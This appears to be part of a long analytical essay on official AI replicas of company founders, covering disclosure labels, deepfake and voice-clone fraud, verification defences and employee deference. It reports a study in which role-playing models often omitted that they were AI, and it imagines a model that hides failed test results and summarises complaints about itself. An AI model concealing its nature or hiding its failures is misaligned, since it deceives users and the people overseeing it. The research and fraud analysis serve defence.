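The follow-up study *IRL Dittos* (Lee, Junuzovic and colleagues, 2025) used a real language model, and participants encountered its mistakes. With an intern's consent, researchers projected a life-sized copy of the intern's head and torso in an office hallway. The copy read a book until somebody approached, then started a conversation in the intern's cloned voice. Over four days, 21 people interacted with it, and 12 of them gave interviews.

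The intern's friends mostly enjoyed the copy, and one used it to arrange to meet the intern at a café. People who barely knew the intern weren't sure whether to treat the copy as a colleague or a machine. The copy interrupted people, mentioned an office birthday party that didn't exist, and corrected someone's pronunciation of a name. It also surprised an employee by bringing up the employee's interest in ships, which the intern had heard about from someone else.

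Two passers-by who had never met the intern blamed these problems on the technology and thought no worse of the intern. An employee who knew the intern only from work meetings found it harder to tell the technology's faults from the intern's. The employee asked "Can I blame the IRL Ditto for being rude" and wondered whether the intern was like that. The hallway interviews don't cover anyone in the position of most of Meta's staff, who know a great deal about Mark Zuckerberg but have never met him. An intern, unlike Zuckerberg, also has no power over anyone's pay.

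### The Wade test

The best evidence about a chief executive comes from *The Wade Test* (Choudhury, Vanneste and Zohrehvand, 2024), which tested whether an AI could pass for Wade Foster, the head of Zapier. Zapier sells office automation software and is not known for building AI models. The researchers trained an AI on Foster's earlier communications, then showed employees answers from Foster and from the AI and asked who had written each answer and how helpful it was.

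Employees recognised the AI's answers 59% of the time and took the other 41% or so for Foster's own. This was only somewhat better than guessing, though these people read their chief executive's messages as part of their jobs. The answers also came without a face or voice, which could have made them more convincing. A company that sent such answers under its founder's name without a label would deceive many of its own staff.

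The second finding matters more for companies that intend to be honest. When employees believed an answer came from the AI, they rated it as less helpful, even when Foster had written it. Taken alone, that result is ambiguous. Employees may have rated an answer lower because they thought a machine wrote it, or they may have guessed that a machine wrote it because the answer was poor.

The researchers ran a second study to separate these explanations. They showed a general audience public statements by several chief executives and statements by an AI meant to mimic them, and varied the labels independently of the true source. People rated statements as less helpful when they were labelled as AI, whether a chief executive or the AI had produced them.

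A founder's replica would also affect how staff receive the founder's own messages. Before a replica exists, staff have little reason to suspect that he didn't write them. Once they know one is running, they will sometimes wrongly suspect that it wrote a message of his, and his advice will then seem less useful to them. Keeping the replica out of at least one channel should reduce this effect.

However, people can believe an answer they don't find helpful. An employee can find a labelled answer disappointing and still follow it, especially if it is the only answer she will get.

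### Managers who write with AI

Readers seem to lose more trust in praise than in information when they learn that AI helped write it. The University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?* describes Anthony Coman and Peter Cardon's survey of 1,100 professionals. Participants read versions of a congratulatory email and learned whether the writer had used a low (such as correcting the grammar), medium or high level of AI help.

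| How staff saw the supervisor or message | Low AI help | High AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor is sincere | 83% | 40–52% |
| Message is professional | 95% | 69–73% |

The respondents rated their own use of AI about the same however much it helped, but they judged supervisors more harshly as the amount of help increased. A founder who tries his own replica and finds it acceptable may therefore be a bad judge of how his staff will react to it.

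The University of Florida also reports that employees can often detect AI-written messages. This survey couldn't establish that, because the researchers told people how much AI the writer had used. The Wade test also suggests that detection is poor. The survey does show how people react once they know. It covered only one kind of message, and Coman thinks AI is much safer for reminders and factual announcements. On that view, a replica that explains last year's product strategy would do little harm, while one that congratulates an engineer on a launch could be worse than sending nothing. Meta hoped its replica would make staff feel connected to Zuckerberg, a purpose closer to that of a congratulatory message than a reminder.

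### After a warning

The Wade test and the Florida survey suggest that labels make people think less of a message, but other experiments show that the message can still change what they believe. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026), participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing and then judged whether the person was guilty. The first two experiments used a fictional local official who admitted taking a bribe, and the third used a fictional vegan influencer who admitted that someone had seen her eating meat. Before the video, some participants read that it "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video".

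The second experiment had the most complete design. Its 275 participants saw either a deepfake or a real recording of an actor. They received no warning, a general reminder that deepfakes exist, or the specific warning. They rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty).

| Video | No warning | General reminder | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
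| Real recording | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |

A control group, which watched a version with noise covering the incriminating words, gave an average rating of −0.29. The unlabelled deepfake therefore raised the rating by 2.43 points. The specific warning reduced this effect by 1.52 points, or about 63%.

Some people didn't believe the warning, but that explains only part of the influence the video still had. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who received the warning agreed that the video was a deepfake. More than half of those 52 still cited its content as a reason to think Carter guilty, compared with 12% of the control group.

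Participants had little other evidence, though, and they knew the case was made up. Some may have treated the confession as a hint about how the story was meant to go. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule out such explanations. The people in the videos were also strangers to the participants, so the experiments don't show whether a famous face would keep more or less of its influence after a warning.

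Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, repeated the basic test with 1,250 people and a different crime. A synthetic witness claimed to have seen a local politician driving away from a hit-and-run accident. The warning was blunter than most labels would be, because it added that the content was likely to be false. It made people much more doubtful about the video and weakened their belief in the politician's guilt, but they still believed in his guilt more than people who never saw the witness. Here too, the face was a stranger's and the case was fictional. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes a separate study in which fact-checks similarly failed to repair all the damage that deepfakes did to politicians.

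It is uncertain how much of this influence comes from the face. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) compared homemade political deepfakes with the same false stories told in text or synthetic audio. The videos planted false memories and in some cases cut people's stated intention to vote for a candidate by up to 20%, but they weren't consistently more effective than plain text. If that holds for founders, a text-only replica could mislead people nearly as well as a photorealistic one, and banning only realistic faces would achieve little. A follow-up found no measurable lasting effect on beliefs or memories after a proper debriefing. Correcting a specific false claim afterwards may therefore work better than a general notice beforehand, which is a good reason to tell employees when a founder finds a mistake in his replica's log.

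A label is probably weaker on an official replica than on these deepfakes. Labeling a confession as fake gives people a reason to ignore it. But an employee who reads that she is talking to an AI version of Zuckerberg also knows that Meta built it and trained it on his thinking, so she may reasonably conclude that its answer is close to what he would say. To make her doubt the answer when she should, the label would have to include how often the replica is wrong about questions like hers. Nobody seems to have tested such a label on a replica.

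The general reminder didn't make people more likely to think the deepfake was fake, but it lowered their belief in both the fake confession and the real one. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against using such reminders at all. A company that told its staff that "some executive messages may be AI-generated" would risk making employees trust the founder's genuine messages less without making them better at spotting the replica's. The company should instead label each thing the replica says.

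False labels also mislead people. Participants who read that the real recording was a deepfake became more inclined to think it was one, and they judged Carter less guilty. A founder who regrets a remark he made in a chat can therefore say that it came from his replica, and some of his staff will believe him.

### The price of admitting it

Disclosure also affects how people see the person using the AI. In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found that people consistently trusted someone less when that person disclosed using AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or required. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. The people being judged included supervisors, subordinates and professors, and the tasks ranged from communication and analysis to art.

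Keeping quiet about using AI was risky too, because trust fell further when a third party revealed it than when the person admitted it. Schilke and Reimann also found that the loss of trust from disclosure was smaller, though still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate.

A label can reduce trust in a speaker without stopping people from believing what they heard. These findings are compatible because Schilke and Reimann asked how far people trusted the person who used AI, while Clark and Lewandowsky asked whether people relied on what a video contained. Suppose an employee asks a labelled replica of the founder about opening an office in Paris, and it answers that he is against the idea. The label may make her think less of him for sending a machine to talk to her, but she may still drop her proposal, even if the answer is wrong.

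Judging by their published summaries, none of the 13 experiments involved a replica of the person who disclosed using AI. Trust might fall further when the AI has the person's face, or it might fall less, because people don't expect a founder to talk to 79,000 people himself and a replica looks less like a shortcut than an AI-written thank-you note does.

### Why a company might label faintly

A company that wants to keep its founder's credibility has a reason to choose a label that satisfies the rules and that few people notice. Let $s$ be the share of the audience who notice the label, and $D$ the trust that each of them withdraws. The rest take the replica for the founder. Some fraction $p$ of them learn the truth later from someone else, and each of those withdraws a larger amount, $E$. The average loss of trust per person is then

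$$L = sD + (1-s)\,pE$$

Making the label fainter lowers $s$, and this reduces the loss whenever $pE$ is smaller than $D$. Suppose that exposure costs half as much again as disclosure, so that $E = 1.5D$. A faint label then pays as long as fewer than two-thirds of the people who miss it ever find out. If only a tenth notice it and a fifth of the others find out later, the company loses

$$0.1D + 0.9 \times 0.2 \times 1.5D = 0.37D$$

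or a little over a third of what a label that everyone noticed would cost. These numbers are invented, but the conclusion needs only two assumptions, that labels cost some trust and that exposure is unlikely. The company can also tell anyone who complains that the notice was there all along, which may make $E$ smaller.

Letting a company choose the size and wording of its labels therefore makes weak labels more likely. An outside rule can remove that choice, as Article 50 of the EU's AI Act partly does by requiring a clear notice. Regular checks on whether the labels work would also help. A company could ask a random sample of users, after their conversations, whether they had been talking to the founder or to an AI, and publish how many got it wrong.

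AI developers have less excuse than most companies for using faint labels internally. Their employees are more likely than other people to like the technology and think it accurate, and people with those views penalise disclosure least. The temptation to use faint labels is greater when the audience is the public.

### Whether the system admits to being an AI

A label is outside the conversation, and people may miss or forget it. They can also ask the replica what it is, but the answer depends on the model. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, tested how much a model's assigned role affects its answer. He gave each of sixteen open-weight models, which anyone can download, four professional roles: neurosurgeon, financial adviser, small-business owner and classical musician. For comparison, he also ran the models with no role and as an ordinary AI assistant.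 Each conversation had four questions about how the speaker had acquired its knowledge, how it reasoned and what its limits were. Another model then checked 19,200 answers for any direct or indirect acknowledgement that the speaker was an AI.

Without a professional role, the models acknowledged it in at least 99.8% of answers. With one, the figure fell to 36.2%. The role made a large difference:

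| Assigned role | Answers that acknowledged being an AI |
|---|---|
| Financial adviser | 60.1% |
| Small-business owner | 34.3% |
| Classical musician | 26.5% |
| Neurosurgeon | 24.0% |

The "neurosurgeon" acknowledged being an AI in only 3.8% of answers to the first question, which asked how it had acquired its knowledge. In one conversation a model described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations. The average rate at which individual models in professional roles acknowledged being an AI ranged from 2.8% to 74.2%, and model size explained very little of the difference.

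These figures mean that the models left out being AI two times out of three, not that they denied it, since none of the questions asked directly whether the speaker was an AI. The roles were also invented people, whereas a founder's replica could draw on a real biography. If someone asked how it knew that a supplier was unreliable, it might describe a dinner that the founder actually attended. That answer would be harder to recognise as fiction than a made-up residency, because the listener could confirm that the dinner took place.

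In a separate experiment with the neurosurgeon role, Diep added the line "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the instructions, and acknowledgements rose from 22.7% to 66.6%. The effect of this line varied widely between models. Telling the models to prioritise honesty in general raised the figure only to 26.2%. Describing the role openly as role-play lowered it to 12.4%, perhaps because this encouraged the models to stay in character. Diep didn't test the closed models that the largest developers sell, so a current version of Claude or GPT may do much better.

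A company can test whether its replica will claim to be the founder by questioning it under the exact instructions it will run with. The questions should be ones employees would really ask, such as "Is this actually you?" or "Did you write this yourself?" If the replica answers 300 such questions without claiming to be the founder, the true failure rate is probably below 1%. The company would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model or the instructions.

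### What developers' own rules require

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a document on how their models should behave. Anthropic's, published in January 2026, is called a constitution. It allows a business that builds on Claude to give the model another name and personality, and to keep some information confidential. But the business can't have Claude deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know, or deceive users into thinking they are talking to a human. Role-play that the user set up doesn't count as lying, because the user knows it is role-play.

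Jeremy Allaire's double at Circle runs on Claude, so these rules should apply to it. It may answer in his manner, but if an employee seriously asks whether Allaire is typing, it should say that he isn't. This rule protects employees less if they never ask, because the double can speak as "I" for an hour without saying what it is. They would then have to rely on the label.

OpenAI's Model Spec leaves more to whoever writes the instructions. In its 2025 versions, the rule against lying to users is a default that businesses and users can override with explicit instructions, although other rules still limit what those instructions may require. OpenAI's usage policies forbid using a person's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. Like most likeness laws, this policy does not protect employees from being misled by a simulation of their founder if the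 founder has consented to it.

Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but Diep's results show that an instruction about honesty can fail once a model has a role to play. Circle can't rewrite Claude's constitution, whereas a developer that makes a replica of its own founder could weaken its own rules without asking anyone outside the company.

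## Whether official replicas make fraud easier

Labeling and honesty rules for companies don't stop criminals from copying a founder without permission. Defenders of official replicas argue that fraudsters already have all the recordings they need, and the fraud cases so far and the listening experiments support this. There is much less evidence on whether employees who are used to an AI replica of their boss are easier to deceive.

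### How the fraud works

In executive-impersonation fraud, a criminal poses as someone whose instructions an employee normally follows. The criminal makes an urgent request, often for a supposedly secret deal. The urgency leaves the employee less time to think, and the secrecy stops her from asking a colleague, who would probably find the request odd. She may also agree to skip a normal check because the request seems to come from someone entitled to waive it.

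Criminals committed this kind of fraud by email and telephone long before they had voice clones. AI makes the false identity more convincing, but the fraud still fails if the employee checks with a colleague or if the payment needs a second approval.

In 2019 the head of a British energy firm took a call from someone he believed to be his boss at the German parent company. He recognised the man's slight German accent and sent €220,000 to a supposed supplier in Hungary. He refused the caller's request for a second payment because a promised reimbursement hadn't arrived and the call had come from an Austrian number. The first payment had already gone to Mexico. The firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, covered the loss and concluded that software had imitated the voice, although the public evidence for this is mainly the victim's memory of how the caller sounded.

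Arup, a British engineering company, lost HK$200 million (about $25 million) to fraud in Hong Kong in early 2024. An employee received a message about a secret transaction and at first suspected a scam, but stopped doubting it after a video call with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues. Everyone else on the call was fake. The police thought the fraudsters had prepared the video from existing footage. The employee made 15 transfers and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

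A similar attempt on Ferrari failed in July 2024. An executive received messages and then a call from someone who sounded like the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, down to his southern Italian accent. The caller wanted help with a confidential acquisition, but hung up when the executive asked which book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier.

None of those companies develops AI, but AI developers also have finance departments, and recordings of their leaders' voices are easy to find. In October 2025, during a conference held by Nvidia, which does develop AI, a YouTube channel posing as the company's showed a synthetic version of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoting a cryptocurrency scheme. At one point the counter showed about 100,000 viewers, compared with roughly 12,000 for the real stream, though bots may have inflated the larger number. YouTube removed the video, and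 there is no reliable figure for what viewers lost. Nvidia had made its own toy-like replica of Huang four years earlier, but nothing suggests that it helped the fraudsters, who had years of his keynotes to work from.

### The cases and losses of 2026

The largest case to become public in 2026 is an American indictment of Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit. Police in Spain and Britain arrested them between June and September, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. Prosecutors say they and others took about $129 million from companies by impersonating chief executives and lawyers. The three had not been extradited when the department announced the charges on 5 November, and no court has tested the allegations.

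The group targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half, according to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026). An employee, often in accounting, would get an email from the supposed chief executive about a confidential transaction. A phone or video call followed, in which AI imitated the executive's voice and sometimes his face. The fake executive then passed the employee on to another impostor, who posed as a lawyer at a well-known firm and gave the payment instructions. Greig (2026), in *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI to help steal*, lists the alleged losses of six victims. They range from $2.6 million at a Rhode Island bank to $11.5 million at a British technology company and add up to about $32 million, a quarter of the total. Greig does not describe any of the six as an AI developer.

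The supposed lawyer did what a cloned voice couldn't by acting as a second person who confirmed the story and discouraging the employee from looking for a third. *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Soall kept a handwritten script designed to persuade victims not to discuss the matter with colleagues.

Official statistics measure the overall scale of this kind of fraud but do not isolate AI's role well. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 24,768 complaints of business email compromise in 2025, with losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. The category covers criminals who pose as suppliers as well as those who pose as executives. Losses across all types of complaints that mentioned AI came to $893 million. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime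 stats*, only a little over $30 million of that came from business email compromise, or about 1% of all losses from such fraud.

That 1% is almost certainly too low. Victims can report AI only if they realise the fraudsters used it, and the FBI warns of an undercount. In the indictment, prosecutors attribute $129 million to one group, more than four times the FBI's figure, which suggests how large the gap may be. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the alleged scheme ran from 2024 to 2026 and some of its victims were outside the United States.

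British figures, which are broader still, put payment fraud losses at £659.5 million in the first half of 2026. Victims sent £316 million of that themselves after being deceived, 22% more than a year earlier. The figures come from the banks' trade body and are reported in *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (Business Quarter, 2026). Most such frauds do not involve chief executives. A survey described in *Deepfakes Are Becoming a Costly Reality for Businesses, Report Warns* (Palmer, 2026) is more relevant. Three-quarters of the security leaders surveyed said their organisation had faced a suspected deepfake in the past year, and a quarter of the victims had lost more than $1 million. Because the survey counted suspected deepfakes, it is better evidence of how worried these people are than of how many attacks took place.

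None of these figures separates companies that have an official replica from those that don't, but the frauds show that criminals can succeed without one.

### What listeners can hear

A clone of a founder's voice would be little use to a fraudster if people could reliably hear that it was synthetic. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested whether people can, with 220 speakers and 604 listeners. They cloned each speaker's voice with a commercial service, from only two short recordings.

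About half the listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. They didn't know that some voices were synthetic. The typical listener said "same person" 83% of the time when one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, and 11% of the time when the clips came from two real people with similar voices. So listeners could usually tell similar voices apart, and the clones had captured something particular to each speaker.

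The other listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They were right about 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, compared with 50% for guessing. They did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech. In a follow-up with 30 people, the median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips and 77% for unscripted ones, but the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the script from the effect of length. The researchers suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking and asking open-ended questions.

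Real victims would probably do worse than these listeners, who knew that some of the voices were fake and had nothing else to think about. But the clips averaged only about five seconds, and a fraudulent call lasts longer.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that listeners were even worse at telling clones from real voices. They cloned 40 people's voices from about four minutes of speech each, and 50 listeners judged the clones alongside recordings of the real people. The listeners judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices to be human. They scored 0.10 on a standard measure where 0 means no ability to tell the two apart, and that score was not reliably above 0. The researchers had removed breaths and hesitations from all the recordings, so listeners may have lost some clues that a real call would contain, though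 a poor phone line would also hide some of them.

Neither experiment tested voices the listeners knew, and an employee who speaks to the founder every week might notice more. Lavan and colleagues mention related work in which a clone of a familiar voice made a favourable impression only to the extent that it resembled the original. But familiarity can also reassure listeners, as it did the energy executive, who trusted his caller partly because he recognised the accent. Most of Meta's staff know Mark Zuckerberg's voice only from recordings, so they may find a clone reassuring without knowing his voice well enough to catch a mistake.

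Brief training doesn't seem to help people detect synthetic speech either. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026) found that listeners' brains responded differently to real and synthetic speech after training, but the listeners got no better at telling them apart. Longer or better-designed training might help.

### Whether a replica supplies better recordings

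The evidence on this question goes against opponents of official replicas. A public replica gives outsiders hours of clean speech in the founder's voice, but this hardly matters if the founder is famous. Barrington and colleagues needed only two short recordings to clone each speaker's voice, and anyone can find a thousand times as much audio of Sam Altman or Jensen Huang. More audio can still improve a clone, but a fraudster doesn't need a perfect one to deceive someone in a hurry.

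If an engineer has never given a talk, putting a talking replica of her on the company's website publishes the first good recordings of her voice. A criminal could then imitate her in calls to the company's help desk or to her colleagues. Nobody seems to have documented a fraud that began this way, but the listening experiments make it a reasonable worry. The company can avoid the problem by giving the replica a stock voice or making it text-only.

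An official replica may also reveal information that the founder's keynotes don't. If it was trained on internal memos, anyone who questions it can learn what the founder is working on and how he talks about it in private, and knowing both would make an impostor more believable. Only people with access to the replica can learn this from it, which is a reason to keep an internal replica internal and to limit which documents it can draw on.

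### Getting used to a synthetic boss

At a company with no official replica, any synthetic founder is a fraud. An employee who notices that the caller is artificial therefore knows all she needs to know. Suppose the company then launches a replica that makes 200 genuine calls a month, while fraudsters make 2. Of all the synthetic calls, the fraudulent share is

$$\frac{2}{200+2} \approx 0.0099$$

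or about 1%. An employee who notices that the voice is synthetic now has good reason to relax, because 99 times out of 100 it is only the official replica.

This assumes she can always hear the difference, and she can't. A more realistic version uses the accuracy Barrington and colleagues measured. Their listeners judged 60.8% of clones and 32.6% of real voices to be AI. Suppose the founder makes 20 calls a month himself.

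| Caller | Calls a month | Calls that sound synthetic to staff |
|---|---|---|
| The founder | 20 | 6.5 |
| Fraudsters | 2 | 1.2 |
| The official replica, once launched | 200 | 121.6 |

Before the launch, 1.2 of the 7.7 calls that sound synthetic are fraudulent, or about 16%. Only 9% of all calls are fraudulent, so sounding synthetic is a useful hint, but far from proof. After the launch, the fraudulent share of synthetic-sounding calls drops to 0.9%, and such a call is hardly more suspicious than any other. The replica has removed a warning sign, though a much weaker one than the simple calculation suggests. The numbers of calls are invented, and the accuracy figures come from strangers' voices, so only the direction of the change applies to a real company.

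A consistent label would restore part of the warning. If the official replica announces itself on every call, a synthetic voice that claims to be the founder in person is still a fraud. A criminal can copy the label and pose as the replica, but he then has only the replica's authority, which is substantial at a company that lets its replica approve things.

The claim that employees become less alert rests mostly on inference. Lavan and colleagues provide some indirect support. They found that people judge a voice partly by the other voices they hear with it. Listeners called 81% of the real voices human when the rest were fairly obvious synthetic ones, but only 62% of the same recordings when the rest were clones. In another experiment, which mixed all three kinds, listeners called 70% of the clones human, up from 58%. An official replica that sounds a little artificial could therefore make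 a fraudster's better clone seem more human by comparison. But those listeners heard all the voices in one sitting, and months of calls from a replica might or might not teach people to notice its faults.

A large developer could test whether an official replica makes fraud easier. Many companies already send their staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks. Before launching a replica, a company could have testers call a random group of employees, pretending to be the founder, and ask for something improper. It could then repeat the test with another group some months after the launch. To detect a rise in the success rate from 10% to 15%, it would need roughly 700 employees in each group, and Meta has more than enough. The company would have to tell staff in general terms that such tests take place. Publishing the results would do more to settle the question than any listening experiment.

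### An account worth stealing

An official replica needs an account on the company's systems, and someone who takes over that account can impersonate the founder without building a clone. Staff expect the replica to speak as the founder, and it can talk to thousands of them at once. An intruder who can't get into the account might still be able to alter the documents the replica draws on, so that it gives false answers from its official account.

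Account takeover is a common crime. In 2025, the FBI recorded about 4,700 complaints and $359.7 million in losses from one form of it, in which criminals usually pose as a bank's support staff. *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that account takeover helped push cases filed with Britain's National Fraud Database above 220,000 in the first half of 2026. Most of these accounts belong to ordinary customers. No public case seems to involve a hijacked replica of an executive, so that danger is inferred from account takeover in general.

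An intruder could already take over the founder's email, but the replica's account adds to the danger. Several engineers and perhaps an outside supplier need access to run it, and nobody finds it strange when it contacts employees whom the founder has never met. The intruder's potential gain depends mainly on what the replica is allowed to do. If it can only answer questions in a chat window, the intruder can mislead people and read what they have told it. If it can also approve payments or open files, the intruder can do those things too.

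### Checks that don't depend on the voice

The most dependable defences work even if the imitation is perfect. The simplest is to hang up and call back on a number from the company's own directory. This would probably have saved Arup its money, since a later check with head office exposed the fraud. The number must not come from the caller. In the American indictment, the "chief executive" supplied a lawyer to confirm his story. At a company the size of Meta, most employees can't ring the founder, so they need a finance or security team that can quickly check for them.

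Agreed questions worked at Ferrari, but an official replica makes them weaker. If Vigna had had a replica that could search his recent messages, anyone chatting with it might have learned about the book. A company that runs a replica should choose answers that aren't written down anywhere, and change them after use. Junior employees will still find it hard to quiz the founder, which was easier for an executive at Ferrari.

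Seeing someone's face on a video call no longer proves who they are. Arup's employee saw several faces and was still deceived. In a separate case involving a telecommunications company, the US Department of Justice alleges that executives kept a departed employee on the payroll and pocketed his salary. When the human-resources department asked for a video call with him, the executives allegedly had an impostor use AI to appear with his face.

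Signed channels verify messages mathematically, so recipients don't have to rely on how the sender looks or sounds. The founder's device uses a secret key to attach a code to each message, and the recipient's software can verify that only that key could have produced it. The replica should have a different key, so that staff can tell its messages from his. But a signature only proves which key someone used, so a thief with the founder's unlocked phone can sign messages as well as he can. Ordinary phone calls have no such signature, which is one reason fraudsters like to move people onto them.

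Software that detects synthetic speech may eventually help, but Barrington and colleagues point out that most forensic methods analyze recordings after the fact and that monitoring live calls would raise privacy problems. They also consider inaudible watermarks in synthetic speech, but criminals would use generators that don't add them. A watermark is more useful for the company's own replica, because an employee's software could warn her if a caller claims to be the replica but the audio lacks the mark.

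A rule that the replica never asks for money, access or secrecy restores much of the warning that its launch removed. In the example with 200 genuine calls and 2 fraudulent ones, any synthetic caller who asks for a payment is then a fraud. The rule must have no exceptions to work this well. If the genuine replica asked for a payment in one call out of a hundred, it would make 2 such requests a month, as many as the fraudsters, so a request would be equally likely to be genuine or fraudulent. The company should therefore instruct the model not to ask and also prevent its payment and access systems from acting on anything the replica says.

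A fraudster can get round this by claiming to be the founder himself, who does sometimes authorise payments. To guard against that, a company needs a second person whose approval the first can't waive. Brinsa's *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* describes an attempt on a New York investment bank from the same indictment. An employee who had spent the afternoon on the phone with a fake chief executive authorised a transfer of about $2.85 million, but the back office staff, who hadn't spoken to the impostor, stopped it.

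AI developers may have a back office that can hold a payment request but no similar check on other things a criminal would want. An engineer may be able to share an unreleased model or a colleague's credentials without anyone else's approval. Most of the public cases concern money, so they give little idea of how often criminals try to get models or credentials. A developer that gives its founder a replica should first require two people to approve any copying of a model, even when the founder asks for it.

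## Dissent, approval and correction inside the company

A rule that two people must approve the copying of a model protects a developer only if the second person is willing to refuse. Most internal checks similarly depend on someone telling the person in charge that a plan is wrong, and on that person making a decision that others can recognise as his. An official replica can interfere with both, even if no criminal ever uses it.

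The problem is worse at an AI developer because its staff are supposed to report faults in the same kind of system that may be receiving the report. If a bank clerk tells a replica of her chief executive about a bad loan, the software has nothing to do with the loan. But suppose an engineer at a developer finds that a new model hides failed test results, and the founder's replica runs on that model. Her complaint then goes to the system it is about, presented as the man who decides on the release, and that system may also write the summary he reads. No developer is known to work this way, and a company could avoid the worst of the problem by running the replica on an older model. Still, an employee who seems to have the founder's attention will probably raise whatever worries her.

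She may also have more reason than most to keep quiet. HRreview's *Employees 'stay silent' over harmful AI errors at work* describes a report warning that pressure to embrace AI could discourage people from speaking up, for fear of looking resistant to innovation. That warning was about employers in general, but at a company that sells AI, enthusiasm for it is close to a job requirement.

### Deference to the founder

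Employees may hesitate to contradict something that looks and sounds like the person who sets their pay. Nobody seems to have tested this with a founder's replica, but several experiments compare obedience to human and artificial bosses.

In four experiments, Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (*Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors*) found that people followed unethical instructions less when they came from an AI supervisor than from a human one, and traced the difference to people's sense that an AI has less of a mind. This is reassuring for anyone who fears blind obedience to machines, but Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024, *Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors*) found that people also followed an AI supervisor's ethical advice less, because they worried less about how it would judge them. They followed the advice more when the AI was more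 humanlike.

People respond to robots in much the same way. In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, people who wanted to stop practising a task were more likely to continue if a human coach asked them to than if a robot did, however humanlike the robot was, though most continued when a robot asked too. Military cadets, who are used to a chain of command, were no more compliant than civilians.

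One recent experiment found almost no difference in how often people obeyed a rule set by an AI and one set by a person. Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, showed each of 977 Americans 20 ten-cent coins, which vanished one per second until the participant pressed a button. The rule was to wait until a minus sign turned into a plus, which took 12 seconds and so cost them $1.20. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it hurt no one. Of the participants who believed ChatGPT had set the rule, 64.3% obeyed it, compared with 63.9% of those who believed another person had.

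An artificial boss therefore has considerable authority, though often less than a human one. A founder's replica probably has more authority than the systems in these experiments, because it represents someone with real power who may read the conversation. Suri and colleagues also found that people who felt closer to the rule setter, whether human or AI, were more willing to follow the rule when they thought others would. The researchers didn't assign closeness at random, so it may not be the cause. But Meta hoped its replica would make staff feel closer to Mark Zuckerberg. If it succeeded, it might also make them more obedient.

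Preparation can also be a form of deference. Uber's staff rehearse presentations with their AI version of Dara Khosrowshahi before giving them to him, according to Entrepreneur. Uber isn't an AI developer, but staff at one could obviously use a replica in the same way. If the replica's responses suggest that the founder will ask about cost, an engineer can prepare an answer, and practice may help a nervous junior argue better. If the responses suggest that he won't like the idea, she may drop it. A company could find out which happens more often by checking how many proposals tried on the replica later reach the founder, and how much they have changed by then.

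### Talking on the record

Employees who know that the founder reads his replica's log have a reason to hold back. But research on interviews often finds that people are more open with machines than with other people.

*Why do survey respondents disclose more when computers ask the questions?* compared a human interviewer with a computer that used the same interviewer's voice, among other arrangements, in a laboratory study of 235 people. Answers to ten questions differed between the two, generally because people disclosed more to the computer. In *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* (2025), 14 participants found it easier to disclose some things to a chatbot, 6 preferred a human, and 44 saw no great difference. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), Zhang, Kim and colleagues had 15 students talk to an AI interviewer by voice and then discuss the experience with a researcher. Five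 said they felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody seemed to be watching or judging them.

These results support using machines to collect complaints, but not giving those machines a face. Pickard's *Using computer automated systems to conduct personal interviews* tested whether the mere presence of a human face inhibits disclosure. The 158 students disclosed more to a computer with only a voice than to interviewers with faces, and no more to an animated face than to a real person. The animated interviewer was a stranger, and employees would presumably disclose even less to the simulated face of someone who could fire them.

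The interviews also differ from work because no employer was listening. The students who felt unobserved were talking about their use of AI tools and had nothing to lose. An employee who knows that the founder reviews the log can't feel unobserved unless she forgets about it, though she may well forget. *Disclose with Care* (2026) tested chatbot interviews on a sensitive topic with 188 people and confirmed that participants tend to overshare. So employees may at first tell a replica more than is good for them. If one of them then suffers for a remark, the rest will learn to keep quiet.

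*Disclose with Care* also tested a remedy, letting people revise the transcript at the end of the interview. When an AI helped them edit, they removed identifying details and the answers remained useful to the researchers. A developer could do the same before the founder sees anything. That would protect a developer in a large department better than one on a team of six, where colleagues could guess who had complained about a particular test.

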